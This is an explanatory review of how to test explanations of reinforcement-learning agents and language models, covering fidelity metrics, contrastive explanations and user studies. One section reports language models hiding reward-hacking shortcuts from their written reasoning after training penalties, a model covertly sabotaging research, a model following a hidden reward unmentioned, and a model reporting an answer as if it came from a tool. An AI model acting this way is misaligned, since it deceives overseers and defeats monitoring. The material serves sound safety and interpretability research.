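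## Do the sentences match what the agent does?

Suppose a robot responds only to an orange lamp that lights when the path is icy. The explanation "It takes the long way when the path is icy" is still useful to the gardener by the canal, but it would mislead an engineer who has to find out why the robot drove onto the ice on the morning the bulb failed.

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation must accurately describe the agent's decision process or only predict its behaviour. Ehsan and colleagues defend rationales that make no claim about the process, while Lin and colleagues call an explanation unsound if nothing ties it to the agent's own calculation. One reason to settle for prediction is that anyone with a record of the agent's behaviour can check it, whereas a complete account of a neural network would run to thousands or millions of numbers. But an explanation that gives the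 wrong reason predicts well only while the wrong reason and the right one occur together, and people who rely on it get no warning when that changes.

### Agreement with logged moves

The easiest test is to compare the sentence with a log. Suppose the robot made 100 deliveries last winter:

| | Long way | Short way | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icy | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Dry | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

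"It takes the long way when the path is icy" implies that the robot takes the short way when the path is dry. This matches the robot's route on 90 of 100 trips (36 icy and 54 dry), so the sentence's behavioural fidelity is 90%. It wrongly implies the long way for 4 of the 58 short trips and the short way for 6 of the 42 long ones. The gardener would notice these errors, because the robot comes past unexpectedly on 4 mornings and fails to appear when expected on 6.

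A score of 90% means little without a baseline. "It always takes the short way" agrees with 58 of the trips and explains nothing. If only 5 of the 100 mornings had been icy, and the robot had taken the long way on exactly those, the same empty sentence would have scored 95% and been wrong every time there was ice. Researchers therefore often report the F1 score as well, which for a single action is

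$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Here *TP* counts the times the explanation correctly predicts the action, *FP* the times it predicts the action but the agent does something else, and *FN* the times the agent takes the action but the explanation doesn't predict it. For the long way, the original sentence scores 72/82, or 0.88. "It always takes the short way" scores 0, no matter how rare ice is.

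The log also illustrates a weakness of exact descriptions. Hayes and Shah's method allows no exceptions, and the robot took both routes in both kinds of weather, so the method would produce no description, even though "when the path is icy" is right nine times in ten.

### Describing the usual case

Terra and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They recorded at least 10,000 steps from trained agents in CartPole, Mountain Car, Lunar Lander and a simulated mobile-phone network. Hayes and Shah's method produced no explanation for CartPole or Mountain Car. CartPole's state consists of four measurements. If each can be only "low" or "high", there are 16 kinds of state. The agent had taken the same action at least once in each, so the shortest formula that covers all 16 has no conditions.

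Their replacement describes what is usually true instead of what is always true:

1. A language model turns the user's question into a database query, which finds the logged states in which the agent took the action.
2. The software converts each measurement into a level, such as "low" or "high".
3. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, groups similar states.
4. In each group, the software keeps the most common kinds of state until they cover a set share of the group, such as 70%.
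5. Any measurement that has the same level in all of these states becomes part of the group's condition.
6. A template joins the measurements with "and" and the groups with "or".

In the delivery robot's log, 36 of the 42 long trips (86%) were on ice. If the long trips form a single group, the software ignores the six dry ones and answers "when the path is icy". If it had to cover all 42 trips, it would include the dry ones and have no condition to give. In the experiments, requiring full coverage reduced average agreement with the agents from 67.4% to 63.1%, which suggests that the rarest states are mostly exceptions.

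Terra and colleagues also asked three language models to write the summaries. The models left out some of the information and made mistakes in presenting the rest, so the researchers kept the template.

To score the text, the software converts it back into rules that choose an action. This requires a way to settle conflicts, because the same condition can appear under two actions. The version that worked best gives each condition *c* listed under action *a* the weight

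$$w_{c,a}=\frac{N_{c,a}}{N_c}$$

where *N*_c is the number of logged states that meet the condition and *N*_{c,a} is the number of those in which the agent took the action. For the long way on ice, the weight is 36/40, or 0.9. In a new state, the rules add up the weights of the matching conditions for each action and choose the action with the highest total. If no condition matches, they use the nearest one.

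With only two levels per measurement, the rules agreed with the agents' logged actions as follows:

| Task | Hayes and Shah's method | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | No explanation | 73.2% |
| Mountain Car | No explanation | 75.1% |
| Lunar Lander | 42.8% | 41.4% |
| Antenna tilt | 72.0% | 72.6% |

These figures are averages over several settings. Clustering has the advantage here of always returning an explanation, but its F1 scores were lower in both tasks where a comparison was possible, at 28.9% against 35.1% in Lunar Lander and 52.4% against 60.2% for the antennas. In Lunar Lander, though, it needed only about 24 conditions, compared with 57 for the older method.

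Finer levels helped more. With the best settings for everything else, average agreement across the four tasks rose from 74.7% with two levels to 80.2% with five and 79.8% with six. The average F1 score rose from 59.1% to 75.1%. There were also fewer contradictions, as the number of conditions that appeared under more than one action fell from 2.9 to 0.8 with five levels. However, the explanations grew from 15 conditions to about 20. A program can easily apply 20 conditions, but a person who has just heard them would be unlikely to predict the agent's action 80% of the time.

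These percentages may overstate how good the explanations are, for two further reasons. Terra and colleagues used the same logs to write the explanations and to score them, so agreement on new data could be lower. Their software also chooses the boundaries between levels to fit the agent's behaviour, which can change what the words mean. In their example, a telecoms engineer calls signal quality "high" above 13 decibels, but a boundary of 10 might separate the agent's actions better. An explanation that used 10 would then agree with the agent more often, but the engineer would still read "high" as above 13.

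### Running the explanation as a policy

A stricter test uses the rules to choose the actions, so that their mistakes affect the situations that follow. In CartPole, rules that agreed with 73.2% of the logged actions averaged only 17.4% of the highest score in that task. A few wrong pushes at critical moments are enough to drop the pole, even if most of the others are right.

This test is stricter about whether an explanation is complete enough to do the task. But it isn't a stricter measure of whether the explanation describes this particular agent, because a set of rules can do well by behaving differently from the agent. The delivery robot's log makes this clear. The long way is worth 15, and the short way is worth 17 when dry and 10.1 on ice, so the average reward for each policy over the 100 mornings would be:

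| Policy | Agreement with the log | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Long when icy, short when dry | 90% | 16.2 |
| The robot's own choices | 100% | 15.9 |
| Always long | 42% | 15.0 |
| Always short | 58% | 14.2 |

Following the sentence would earn more reward than the robot does, because the sentence leaves out the robot's ten mistakes. "Always long" describes the robot less accurately than "always short", but following it is a better way to deliver parcels.

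Terra and colleagues' results show the same pattern. In Lunar Lander, the rules from Hayes and Shah's method matched the agent's actions slightly more often than those from clustering but scored much worse, at −69.2 against −35.2 on a scale from −100 to 100. In Mountain Car, where −100 means failure, rules with two levels matched 87.9% of the agent's actions and scored −69.7, while rules with six levels matched 90.5% but scored −81.7. Adjusting the boundaries in the five-level version to remove contradictions improved both measures, raising the match rate to 92.8% and the score to −63.2.

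The antenna task is the closest to real use. Seven simulated base stations serve 10,000 users, and at each step an agent tilts its antenna up by one degree, down by one degree, or not at all. The reward gives a weight of 0.6 to coverage and 0.4 to signal quality. Over 20 steps, the agent and four sets of rules earned:

| Policy | Agreement with the agent | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | – | 11.08 |
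| Clustering, two levels | 70.4% | 10.88 |
| Hayes and Shah's method | 72.0% | 10.54 |
| Clustering, six levels, adjusted for F1 | 80.2% | 10.10 |
| Clustering, six levels | 78.9% | 9.94 |

The rules that best described the agent scored 9% lower than the agent itself, while the rules that described it worst scored only 2% lower. The two-level rules did slightly better than the agent on coverage but worse on quality. Terra and colleagues ran ten simulations per setting, so chance may account for some of these differences. They conclude that operators should use six levels to understand the agent and two to replace it.

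Replacing the agent with the rules that explain it is an underrated option. If the operator switches off the neural network and lets the two-level rules tilt the antennas, the rules are the decision process, so the explanation matches it by construction. The antennas' reward drops by 2%, but in CartPole and Lunar Lander the rules would fail at the task.

### When the lamp and the ice come apart

Suppose the delivery robot that produced the log responds to the lamp, and the lamp was lit on all 40 icy mornings and no others. The log stays the same, so "long when icy" still scores 90%, as does "long when the lamp is lit".

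The next winter has the same weather, but the lamp's bulb is broken, so every morning the robot behaves as it used to on dry ones, taking the short way nine times in ten. On the 40 icy mornings, it takes the short way 36 times and the long way 4 times. The agreement of "long when icy" with the robot's choices falls to 58%, while that of "long when the lamp is lit" stays at 90%, because the lamp is never lit and the sentence always predicts the short way.

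Finding the problem from logs would take a long time. If the bulb fails on one morning in 200, there is an 82% chance that it works on all 40 icy mornings of a given winter. The first sign of the problem would be the robot driving onto the ice.

A surrogate model can't solve this problem, because a decision tree that tests the ice and one that tests the lamp make the same predictions on the log. A sentence based on either tree accurately describes that tree but may be false of the robot.

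An explanation can match an agent's actions in every possible situation and still be wrong about why the agent chose them. Two robots might both take the long way whenever an orange lamp is lit, one because it calculates that the short way would probably end in a fall, and the other because it has a fixed habit of turning away from orange lights. The explanation "it expected to fall" is true only of the first, but no observation of their routes could distinguish the two.

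### Changing what the agent observes

In a simulator, an engineer can separate the ice from the lamp with four runs, two of which use combinations that never occurred in the log:

| Ice | Lamp | Robot that responds to ice | Robot that responds to the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | On | Long | Long |
| No | Off | Short | Short |
| Yes | Off | Long | Short |
| No | On | Short | Long |

Either of the last two rows is enough to choose between these two robots, so this test is far quicker than waiting for a bulb to fail.

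Removing one factor at a time can miss the reasons for an action when any one of them is enough to cause it. Suppose a robot takes the long way if it detects either ice or a lit lamp. On an icy morning with the lamp lit, the robot still takes the long way if an engineer removes only the ice or switches off only the lamp. A method that stops there could conclude that neither matters. Removing both shows that at least one does, and adding each separately to a morning with no ice and the lamp off shows that either is sufficient.

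The network also was not trained on the unusual combinations. If the robot hesitates when it sees ice without a lamp, it may only be reacting to an unfamiliar scene, and the hesitation may not show how it decides on ordinary mornings.

These tests still can't distinguish the robot that calculates the risk of a fall from the one that avoids orange lights. Telling them apart requires access to the computation between the input and the action.

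### Language models that give their own reasons

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train large language models, many of which write out their reasoning before they answer or act. As with the driving models that Manalu and colleagues tested, it isn't clear whether the written reasons have much to do with the actions. But a language model's actions are often text or code, so researchers can compare what it did with what it wrote.

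One common mismatch involves reward hacking, where a model earns the reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. For example, a model told to write a program that passes a set of tests might write one that only recognises the tests. If the shortcut appears in the model's reasoning, a person or another program can catch it.

Developers may therefore be tempted to penalise a model for writing about shortcuts, and Google once did so by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning during one training run. The model left 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned at the start of training and 36.4% by the end, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

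The model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, so someone who read only its reasoning would have thought it was improving. But features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only about a tenth.

In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept writing about shortcuts roughly as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although the run was small and didn't produce a released model. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

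The result also raises a concern about methods that reward explanations a judge approves of, as Foutter and colleagues did with their driving model. Such a reward can make the explanations more accurate, or it can teach the model to write what the judge likes.

Researchers at Anthropic treat a model's written reasoning as one piece of evidence among several. When they investigated models that had covertly sabotaged research the models objected to, they also considered which alternatives the models had, and whether the behaviour changed in similar runs or when they removed part of the setup.

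### Translating and changing the internal state

A neural network turns its input into an output through long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe a list of activations in words. A second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the list. Training adjusts both to reduce the average error

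$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2\bigr]$$

where *h* is the original list, *z* is the description, and *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction. This resembles Yang and colleagues' reward for explanations from which a reader can infer an agent's action, except that here the reader has to recover the internal state that led to the action. The trained pairs recover about 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

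A reconstruction could be good even if the words don't mean what they appear to mean, because the two copies could have developed a private code that uses word order or punctuation to carry information. To check this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

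The descriptions can also be used to test directly whether a reason affects the agent's action. In one experiment, the instructions to Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward.

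The translated activations did mention it. The researchers edited the translation so that even numbers earned a penalty instead of a reward, then converted both versions back into activations. They added the difference between the two to the model's own activations at a single point in the text. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and the increase was larger than after a random change. The edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number, so this is good evidence that the model's internal representation of the reward influenced its choice. If a similar translator existed for the delivery robot's network, an engineer could test in the same way whether the network represents a risk of falling and whether the route depends on it.

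Such edits don't always work. When Claude had to finish a rhyme about a rabbit, the researchers changed the plan in the translation to a rhyme about a mouse, but its output matched the new plan only about half the time. The old plan may also be stored in parts of the network that the edit didn't change.

In another case, a user gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, so a user would have assumed that the number came from the tool. The translations suggested that the model had already worked out the answer before using the tool. A different technique, which traces how strongly parts of a network influence an output, confirmed that this earlier answer had more influence than the tool's result.

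The translations contain many errors, including references to text that the model never received. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred over several neighbouring words. They could measure this only for claims about the input, because nobody has a correct account of the model's reasoning to check the other claims against. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* avoids calling even a very implausible translation false. If the text is a baking recipe and the translation is about dogs, the network probably isn't representing dogs, but no one can rule it out.

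One response is to test whether the translations help with a task that has a known answer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an automated auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor did better with the translations but still succeeded in only 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% with other tools for examining the network.

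An easier approach is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise a particular pattern in the activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, and that probes can detect this signal as the hacking happens. This helps catch the behaviour, but the signal may not cause it. Only changing the signal would show whether the action depends on it.

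The need for such tools is growing because newer models can reason more without writing it down. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic now concentrates on practical tools instead of a complete account of how a network works, which has proved difficult. Anthropic already monitors its production models using tools that translate activations into text, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

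### Choosing the test for the use

An explanation needs to stay correct under the changes that may occur while someone relies on it, so those are the changes to test. They also determine whether predicting the agent's actions is enough.

Almost nothing will change for the gardener except the weather, and a surprise would do little harm, so it is enough to check the sentence against logged moves, provided the moves are new and icy mornings are scored separately. With only forty icy mornings, that score will be imprecise. If the sentence is right on 36 of them, its true accuracy on ice could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 96%.

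If the antenna operator wants to replace the network with the rules, the relevant test is to run the rules and measure the reward they earn. How often they agree with the network then matters little. An operator who intends to keep the network should prefer the rules that agree with it more often, even if they earn less reward.

The engineer who maintains the delivery robot needs more than prediction, because maintenance involves changing things. Before the city replaces the lamp with a sign, somebody needs to simulate an icy morning without the lamp. Without it, the robot would drive onto the ice whether it calculates the risk of a fall or merely avoids orange lights, so the difference doesn't matter to the city. It would matter to an engineer who wanted to keep the network and correct its estimate of the risk, because a robot that merely avoids orange lights has no such estimate.

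People monitoring a language model that may have learned to omit some of its reasons need the strictest test. If training has affected the written reasons, their agreement with the model's past behaviour is weak evidence, because a model that omits its shortcuts can still give reasons that match everything it did. Monitors need to compare the reasons with the model's behaviour, look for the missing reason in its activations, and change that reason to see whether the behaviour changes too.

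## Do contrastive answers help people understand the agent?

An explanation can be accurate without helping people understand the agent much. In Zhang and colleagues' study, for example, participants predicted an agent's moves better from a language model's interpretation than from a template that correctly listed every condition.

The argument for contrastive explanations is that they can be much shorter because they leave out what the listener already knows. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* reports that, in a test on 1,000 randomly generated plans, the typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer once the full explanation of an action contained more than about ten reasons.

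The argument against contrastive answers is that they take effort to use. "The delivery robot does what the old one did, except on ice" is short, but useless to anyone who has forgotten what the old robot did. Even someone who remembers has to work out the old robot's route before they know the new one's, and that may take more time than reading a longer sentence.

### Describing a whole policy by contrast

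Narayanan and colleagues measured this effort. Their participants saw a maze of 20 by 20 squares with the agent's position marked, and had to say whether the agent would move up, down, left or right, or stay put. A decision tree next to the maze described the agent's whole policy. In the complete version, every branch ended in an action, while in the contrastive version some branches ended in "same as Alice". Participants had memorised the policy of Alice, another player, who moved up if the vertical position was below 10 and down otherwise, but stayed put if something was in the way. Halfway through the experiment, 98% still remembered this policy.

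The 51 participants each answered eight questions, four with each kind of tree. Small trees had 4 or 5 endpoints, and large trees had 9 or 10. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, so they expected few mistakes and used response time as the main measure.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster | Felt easier | Correct answers (complete, contrastive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
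| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete | 86%, 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete | 83%, 72% |
| Large | Large | Complete | No significant difference | 90%, 80% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference | 84%, 92% |

Complete descriptions therefore did better on speed, ease or both whenever they were the same size as the contrastive ones or smaller. When the complete description was about twice as large, neither kind did significantly better. None of the differences in accuracy were significant, but the only one that favoured contrast was in the last row, where contrast shortened the description. Narayanan and colleagues think much larger complete descriptions would favour contrast, but they only tested trees that fitted comfortably on a screen.

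This is good evidence that looking something up in a remembered policy takes effort. But the participants had learned Alice's policy only minutes earlier, and a gardener who had watched the old robot for years might recall its habits without trying. The tree also stayed on the screen during each question, so the experiment measured how quickly people could read a description, not what they had learned about the agent. The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing the practice questions, so the results apply mainly to people who are comfortable with decision trees.

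The delivery robot's policy is too short for contrast to shorten the explanation. "The short way when it's dry and the long way on ice" is about as long as "like the old robot, but the long way on ice". Contrast would shorten the explanation a lot if the two robots shared fifty rules and differed in one.

### Explaining single turns

Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They explained particular turns on a robot's planned route across a map. Their software first looks for critical states, in which the choice of action makes a large difference:

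$$\max_a \omega(s,a)-\min_a \omega(s,a)>\alpha$$

Here *ω*(*s*, *a*) is the robot's expected remaining distance after action *a* in state *s*, and *α* is a threshold the user sets. In one example, the expected distance from square 10 is about 5.7 squares if the robot goes east and 9.7 if it goes south. The gap is 4, so the square is critical when the threshold is zero.

A template then gives a reason that compares the turn with its alternatives, such as "because it leads to the shortest route". Another reason is that it leads to the "most flexible" route, the one that leaves the most important choices open.

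In the user study, 100 people saw three maps with seven kinds of explanation for each, including no explanation. They rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it to be correct. Giving reasons for turns, rather than only announcing them, raised the ratings for understanding. The shortest-route reason also raised trust, but the flexibility reason hardly did. Explaining only the critical turns took people less time than listing every turn, but lowered both ratings.

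One version combined all these features, giving reasons for the critical turns only. People spent much less time on it than on the full list of turns. The researchers had predicted that it would increase understanding, but it did not. Their overall conclusion that contrastive explanations improve understanding therefore fits the single reasons better than the combined version. When people chose between the full list and the critical turns without reasons, 58% preferred the full list and 26% the critical turns. Participants in van der Waa and colleagues' study also liked having plenty of information.

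The study has two limitations. People rated their own understanding and were not asked to predict what the robot would do. Every reason was a comparison, so the results don't show whether a reason without a comparison, such as "because this road leads to the customer", would have worked as well.

### Whose foil is it?

Both results can be right because the participants had different tasks. Narayanan and colleagues' participants had to remember a second policy for the whole maze, while Chen and colleagues' participants only had to compare the directions available at one square, with the map in front of them. Contrastive answers may well burden someone who needs to know a whole policy but help someone who wonders about a single choice.

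Who chose the foil probably also matters. A bystander who asks "why not the short way?" already has the alternative in mind, so comparing the two routes takes little extra effort. In both of these studies, the researchers or their software chose the foil, and participants did not ask any questions themselves.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* shows that people don't always prefer a contrastive explanation when the software picks a foil they weren't thinking of. Its 104 participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three situations. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones, and a third received none. All participants later compared the full and contrastive versions side by side. They preferred the contrastive version in two situations and the full version in two, with no significant preference in the other two.

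In one situation where they preferred the full version, a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The software's foil was tossing the pancake in the air. The pancake has to be ready for either method, so the contrastive explanation left out that it was ready. But someone wondering why the robot didn't wait a little longer would have needed that fact. Michael Winikoff, who ran the study, suggests letting users name the foil themselves.

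Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. But people who received no explanation had medians of 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, not significantly different from either of the other groups. The long, full explanations may simply have reduced trust. The trust results are also less reliable than they appear, because the study excluded 27 people who answered its short and long questions about trust inconsistently.

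The paper also cites an earlier study of self-driving cars, in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but did make people better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. That makes sense, because judging blame involves asking what the driver could have done instead.

### Diagrams and videos of the difference

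Another possibility is that people struggle with the wording rather than the contrast. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents PolicyExplainer as an alternative to text. It answers "why", "why not" and "when" questions with diagrams, using a decision tree fitted to reproduce at least 99% of the agent's choices. For a "why not" question, it makes much the same comparison as Hayes and Shah's method, but draws the conditions for both actions as coloured paths that separate where the conditions differ.

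Ten computer science students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning compared the diagrams with text from Hayes and Shah's method. All ten preferred the diagrams and rated them significantly easier to understand. They spent an average of 59 seconds on a "why not" diagram and 87 seconds on the equivalent text, and some gave up on the text.

This comparison used only a simulated taxi. Afterwards, the students could explore two other tasks with the diagrams alone, stacking boxes and choosing drugs for HIV patients. They found the box-stacking robot the most interesting, because it could hold two boxes but had learned to carry only one at a time. One student said the "why not" question was especially useful there. Three HIV researchers who tried both systems, mainly on the drug task, also found the diagrams easier.

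These results don't show that pictures are better than words, because the "when" diagrams were also shorter than the text. They covered only the three most common cases, while the text gave every condition for an action. As in Chen and colleagues' study, participants didn't have to predict what the agent would do.

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, tested what people had learned. They trained three simulated cars with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants watched four scenes for each car and judged which of two rewards carried more weight for that car. Some saw videos made with COViz, the researchers' method, in which a red rectangle shows where the car would have gone if it had taken its second-best action. Others saw bar charts of the reward decomposition,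 both the videos and the charts, or only the scenes.

| Explanation | Correct, separate groups (115 people) | Correct, same people saw all three (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 31% | – |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The researchers describe COViz and the reward bars as better than guessing, which implies that participants had more than two answers to choose from. Combining the two explanations was significantly better than using either alone in both studies. In the second study, participants always saw the combination last, so practice may have improved their results, but the first study didn't have this problem.

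The two explanations probably help together because each gives information the other lacks. A video of the delivery robot falling into the canal shows what the robot avoids, and the reward bars show that a fall counts for more than two extra steps. But the paper's description suggests that the bars on their own covered only the action the car took, while the combined version also had bars for the foil. If so, part of the improvement may come from making the bars contrastive.

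COViz forces only one different action, which the agent may then undo, as when a car changes lanes and then changes back. Van der Waa and colleagues' foil policies avoid this weakness. Amitai and colleagues reduced it by choosing scenes in which the single action made a large difference to what followed. When they chose typical scenes, people given either explanation alone did not reliably do better than guessing.

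### Liking an explanation and predicting the agent

In the second COViz study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combined explanation last, although it helped them most. A designer who went by their opinions might have discarded it. In the first study, the participants who saw only the scenes scored lowest and gave the highest average satisfaction rating, though the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

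Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers rely too heavily on such opinions. Ratings measure whether people like an explanation and may be willing to use it, but not whether they can use it. Gyevnar and Towers propose tests with right and wrong answers, such as asking participants to predict the agent's next action, pick its goal from a list, or say what would have to change for it to act differently. When a person and the agent share a task, researchers can record their joint score.

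In each of these tests, the explanation must not give away the answer. Predicting the robot's route is trivial if the explanation has just named it, and "it would go the short way if the path were dry" tells people what would have to change for the robot to take that route. People can also guess the answers to some questions easily, so Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that receives no explanation. By these standards, the StarCraft II study of causal explanations measured understanding, while the Frogger ratings measured only people's opinions.

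Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared the two kinds of measure. They trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. A hundred people tried to identify the goal from each of four kinds of explanation and rated how well each kind had helped them understand it.

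| Explanation | Goal identified | Rating for understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of expected rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence that names the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Heat map of the screen | 22.5% | 3.23 |

With the sentence about the next action, people did barely better than the 25% expected from guessing, but they felt it helped them almost as much as the video. They were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers based on it, and only about 28% of those answers were correct. The sentence was short and clear, and people seem to have mistaken understanding it for understanding the agent.

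The rewards did better than the sentence mainly because only the agent that was trying to lose a life expected negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus signs. None of the four explanations was contrastive, and each participant answered only four questions about each kind. But the mismatch between ratings and results is a good reason not to judge contrastive explanations by ratings alone.

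Explanations that improve people's predictions sometimes get better ratings too. Boggess and colleagues' explanations of decentralised teams improved people's predictions and earned higher ratings than the baseline. For "why not" questions, participants read why a task had failed on one map, then predicted what would happen on another. This is a stricter test than asking about the same map, because people can't pass it by repeating the explanation.

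### Accepting the agent's mistakes

Someone who can overrule an agent needs to recognise when it is wrong as well as predict what it will do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes trust, a willingness to give a system the benefit of the doubt, from reliance, a willingness to depend on it. People can over-rely on a system because they trust it too much, make a simple error or want to avoid responsibility. The study, which concerns language models rather than reinforcement-learning agents, records both how often people use the system's predictions and how much they say they rely on it.

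Acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether people over-rely on an agent. Suppose a delivery robot chooses the wrong route on 10 of 100 mornings, and a dispatcher can overrule it. Without explanations, the dispatcher accepts 80% of its good choices and 80% of its bad ones. The dispatcher therefore makes the right decision on 74 mornings, accepting a good choice on 72 and overruling a bad one on 2.

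Now suppose the robot gives persuasive explanations, and the dispatcher accepts 95% of its good and bad choices alike. The dispatcher is then right on 86 mornings, more than before, but catches only one mistake in twenty, down from one in five. The explanations haven't helped the dispatcher tell good choices from bad ones, and a dispatcher who accepted every choice without reading the explanations would have been right on 90 mornings. Researchers therefore need to report acceptance separately for correct and incorrect choices.

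The studies that found more trust in contrastive explanations can't provide these figures. Chen and colleagues' robots followed optimal routes, and *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* describes its systems as trustworthy, so extra trust did no harm. In two of that study's six situations, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Their doubt was a disadvantage because the system was sound, but it might be useful with a faulty robot. Zhang and colleagues' participants didn't reliably notice invented facts, so readers may not catch a robot's mistakes from a fluent explanation.

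### Asking people to explain the robot

People may learn more if they have to work out the contrast themselves. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) borrowed this idea from mathematics teaching, where students often remember a method better after correcting someone else's mistake. Participants watched a simulated robot weigh path length against obstacles and rewards, then took practice tests with feedback. One group only predicted the robot's path, and a second also explained their predictions. A third group saw a wrong path, explained what was wrong with it and then gave the right one, in effect answering "why not this path?" for the robot.

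The wrong paths were mistakes that people had commonly made in an earlier study, so participants were likely to have them in mind as foils. The study tested people again 24 to 36 hours later, which is rare in this field. Between the two tests, the average number of correct paths rose in both groups that gave explanations and fell in the group that didn't, but no difference between the groups was significant. With 39 participants, of whom 30 came back for the second test, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

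Most of the participants' 363 written explanations referred to the costs and rewards that the robot seemed to be weighing, and people who usually reasoned this way tended to predict its path better. This is only a hint, because some of the groups that reasoned differently contained only one to four people, but it fits the case for explaining an agent's choices by their expected results.

### Training an explainer on people's decisions

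If people's preferences are a poor guide, developers could train an explainer on the decisions people make after reading its explanations. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this for a different task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a short text. The explanations are hints about what to look for in the text.

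They first collected 21,263 judgements from 2,452 volunteers and trained a small model to predict how people would decide after reading a given text and hint. They then trained a language model to write hints, with the reward

$$r=\log S(a=y\mid x,e)$$

where *S* is the predicted probability that a person's answer *a* matches the correct answer *y*, given the text *x* and the hint *e*. A hint that raises this probability from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the reward by about 0.18.

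In a test with 1,277 new participants, people who read these hints were right 63.8% of the time, compared with 50.2% for those who saw only the text. With five other kinds of hint, accuracy ranged from 51.2% to 55.2%. One of the five came from a model trained on 18,891 human choices between pairs of explanations, so training on what people preferred helped very little. The same method raised accuracy from 50.7% to 61.7% in a second task, in which people read a speech by an American politician and guessed whether the speaker was a Democrat or a Republican.

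Shu and colleagues also replaced the volunteers with a language model. With the untrained hints, it judged 76.4% of the texts correctly, compared with 51.3% for people. Hints trained on the language model's decisions were the best of the five alternatives, but people still did more than 8 percentage points worse with them than with hints trained on human decisions. This suggests that agent explainers trained with language models as readers, as in Yang and colleagues' method, may help people less than explainers trained with human readers.

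For a reinforcement-learning agent, the correct answer could be the agent's next action. But as with Yang and colleagues' method, a false reason that leads people to the right answer would get the same reward as a true one. The trained hints also nearly give the answer away. For texts written by AI, 81% of the trained hints pointed to features that people associate with AI, compared with less than 40% for every other kind of hint. People who follow such hints will be wrong whenever the explainer is. No group was told only the language model's verdict, so the experiment doesn't show whether the hints taught people anything more.

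### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies compares contrastive and complete answers about a trained agent's choices, using a foil that the listener actually had in mind, and then tests whether people can predict the agent. An experiment could do all of this if participants predicted each choice before seeing it. A wrong prediction would reveal their foil without any need to ask. They would then receive one of five explanations:

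| Explanation | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Contrast with the participant's own prediction | Whether answering the person's actual question helps |
| Contrast with the agent's second-best action | Whether any reasonable foil will do |
| All the reasons for the choice | Whether leaving things out does harm |
| Reasons without a comparison, at the same length as the contrast | Whether the benefit is only brevity |
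| The action alone | How much people learn just by watching |

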